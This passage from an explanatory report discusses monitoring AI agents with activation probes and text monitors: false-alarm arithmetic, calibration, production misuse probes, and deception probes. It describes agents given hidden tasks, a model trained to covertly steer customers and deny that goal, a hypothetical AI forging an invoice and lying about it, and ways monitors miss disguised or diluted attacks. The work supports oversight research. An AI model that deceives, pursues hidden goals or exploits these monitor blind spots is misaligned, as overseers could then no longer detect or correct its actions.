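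It also matters whose regret the model predicts. The purchasing manager would regret the transfer only if caught, while the hospital would regret it as soon as it found out. The records contain no regret about frauds that nobody discovered, so a model trained on those records may not predict any for such frauds.

### How many alarms are real

Most alarms can be false even when the monitor looks accurate. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 actions are bad, and that an alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off for 5% of the harmless ones:

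| | Actions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. If 0.1% of actions were bad, about 2% of alarms would be real. Reviewers who checked only the alarms would also never find the 10 bad actions the monitor missed. To find one, they would have to check about 940 unflagged actions at random.

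Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would make 48% of the alarms real, provided the monitor still caught 90% of bad actions, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer of them. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests whether AI agents lie about their work under pressure, a linear probe for false reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught all the runs with false reports at a 5% false alarm rate, 57% at 2%, and 19% at 1%. The test included 37 such runs, so these percentages are rough.

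The false-alarm rates in *AgentDecept* are per turn, and its agents could take up to 60 turns. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 45% of honest 60-turn runs. Errors within a run are probably related, which would lower this figure, but an overseer should still measure the false-alarm rate per run.

A high share of correct alarms can be misleading too. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) monitors coding agents for repetitive behaviour, and about 86% of its alarms on one dataset were correct. But the paper gives a lift of only 1.02. If lift has its usual meaning, about 84% of all runs failed, so random alarms would have been correct nearly as often. At a much stricter threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures.

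Whether to act on an alarm depends on how much harm the response does. With 495 false alarms for 90 real ones, stopping the agent every time is worthwhile only if stopping a bad action prevents more than 5.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop causes. *RESCUE* (2026) tested this on robots by restoring them to saved states and trying different responses. Some monitors that did well on standard detection measures did more harm than good when the evaluation included false alarms, timing and the downsides of intervening.

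### Calibration

A readout of the chance of success is calibrated if its readings match how often success happens. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the readings. Halving every reading would leave the AUROC unchanged but would halve every fall in value, so an alarm set at −0.2 would miss many of them.

Researchers often fit probes on equal numbers of bad and harmless cases, which makes the readings too high for real use. A reading of 0.9 from such a probe means odds of 9 to 1 that an action is bad. If only 1% of real actions are bad, the correct odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. An overseer can make this correction only if they know the base rate and the cases are otherwise like those in training.

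A threshold that works on one population can fail on another even if the probe ranks cases equally well in both. Suppose the readings for harmless and bad actions each have a standard deviation of 1, with averages of 0 and 3.6. A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms and catches 90% of bad actions. If a new group of users raises all the readings by 1, false alarms rise to 9%. If it lowers them by 1 instead, the monitor catches only 61% of bad actions. Similarly, an alarm for drops in value that suits masters' games would go off constantly in novices' games, where the lead changes hands more often.

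### Probes that screen for misuse

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose thresholds using only short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on other kinds of prompt, including some of about 900,000 tokens:

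| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe that adds up the highest token scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring short passage | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a very long prompt hides a short harmful request, while looking for the highest-scoring tokens makes it likely that some harmless token will trigger an alarm. Scoring passages of ten tokens avoided both problems. Gemini did better than every probe in the table on attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

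Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Gemini, using the probe's output for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Gemini. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty in the error estimates was large.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar system, built by Anthropic, on a month of real traffic. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it answers, and sends suspicious conversations to a second model that reads the text. The probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, but the combined score would have blocked only 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the flagged conversations, so the system could tolerate many false alarms from the probe.

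Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to get around this system and found one serious weakness. In separate tests, the probe and a text classifier made less similar mistakes than two text classifiers did, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone.

### Activations or text

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested how well probes and language models reading the same text could detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, 30% of the probe's alarms would be real, compared with 36% of the language model's. The probe used about a millionth of the compute of some language models with similar accuracy. Single words could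 mislead it. For example, it flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". Training it on as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used improved its accuracy.

Later probes were better than text monitors at monitoring AI agents. For *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on about 163,000 conversations to detect statements that a model believes are false. After each action an agent took, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They took this technique from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research.

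In one set of tests, the researchers told some agents to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. The best probe detected steps towards the hidden task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught at least 25 percentage points more of these steps than a text monitor.

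The text monitors did not have access to the agents' reasoning, which often reveals a hidden plan. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the same steps they used for testing, so the false-alarm rates could differ on other steps. They say false alarms may be a problem in real use.

In another experiment, they trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to behave normally with free users, and to deny having this goal. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those made to free users. They suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not believe it has the goal. A value readout might also change with the model's role, as Gilg and colleagues' preference probe did.

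Text monitors are already used at large scale. OpenAI staff report in *How we monitor internal coding agents* that GPT-5.4 Thinking monitors 99.9% of the company's internal coding-agent traffic, including the agents' reasoning. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise 100,000 alarms on ten million harmless sessions, so it would need a second stage.

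Neither method may be necessary where a program can check the work directly. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a monitor of agents' behaviour with fixed checks, such as recalculating a total. The monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 11 of 63 successful runs. The checks caught 60% with no false alarms, although the researchers had written them after looking at failures in the same runs. The same checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms when a different model did the same tasks.

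### From misuse and deception to value

Value readouts should also need little compute, follow the same false-alarm arithmetic and benefit from a second stage, because none of this depends on what a probe measures. The accuracy figures do not transfer, because experts can usually tell from a prompt whether someone is asking for help with an attack, while the value of an action depends on what happens later and on who will carry out the rest of the plan. The closest evidence is from the robot probes, which caught about two thirds of failures, often late. Jiang and colleagues' value axis might provide similar readings for language models, but they tested it mainly against the model's confidence.

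Deception probes and value readouts can miss different kinds of harm. If an AI assistant forges an invoice and tells a hospital's accountants that it is genuine, a deception probe could detect the lie even while a value readout indicates that everything is going well. An agent that wrongly believes it has a backup may delete a database without lying. A value alarm might catch this if the readout accounts for the missing backup. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that even probes designed for particular kinds of deception varied in how well they detected them, so an overseer cannot assume that one probe covers every kind of harm.

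The second stage may also work less well for value. A reviewer can read a suspicious prompt and decide whether it is harmful, but with an action nobody would have expected, the reviewer must work out whether it is a mistake or an improvement on what people do. If the reviewer cannot understand the agent's plan, the alarm can justify stopping the agent, but it doesn't show whether the plan was good.
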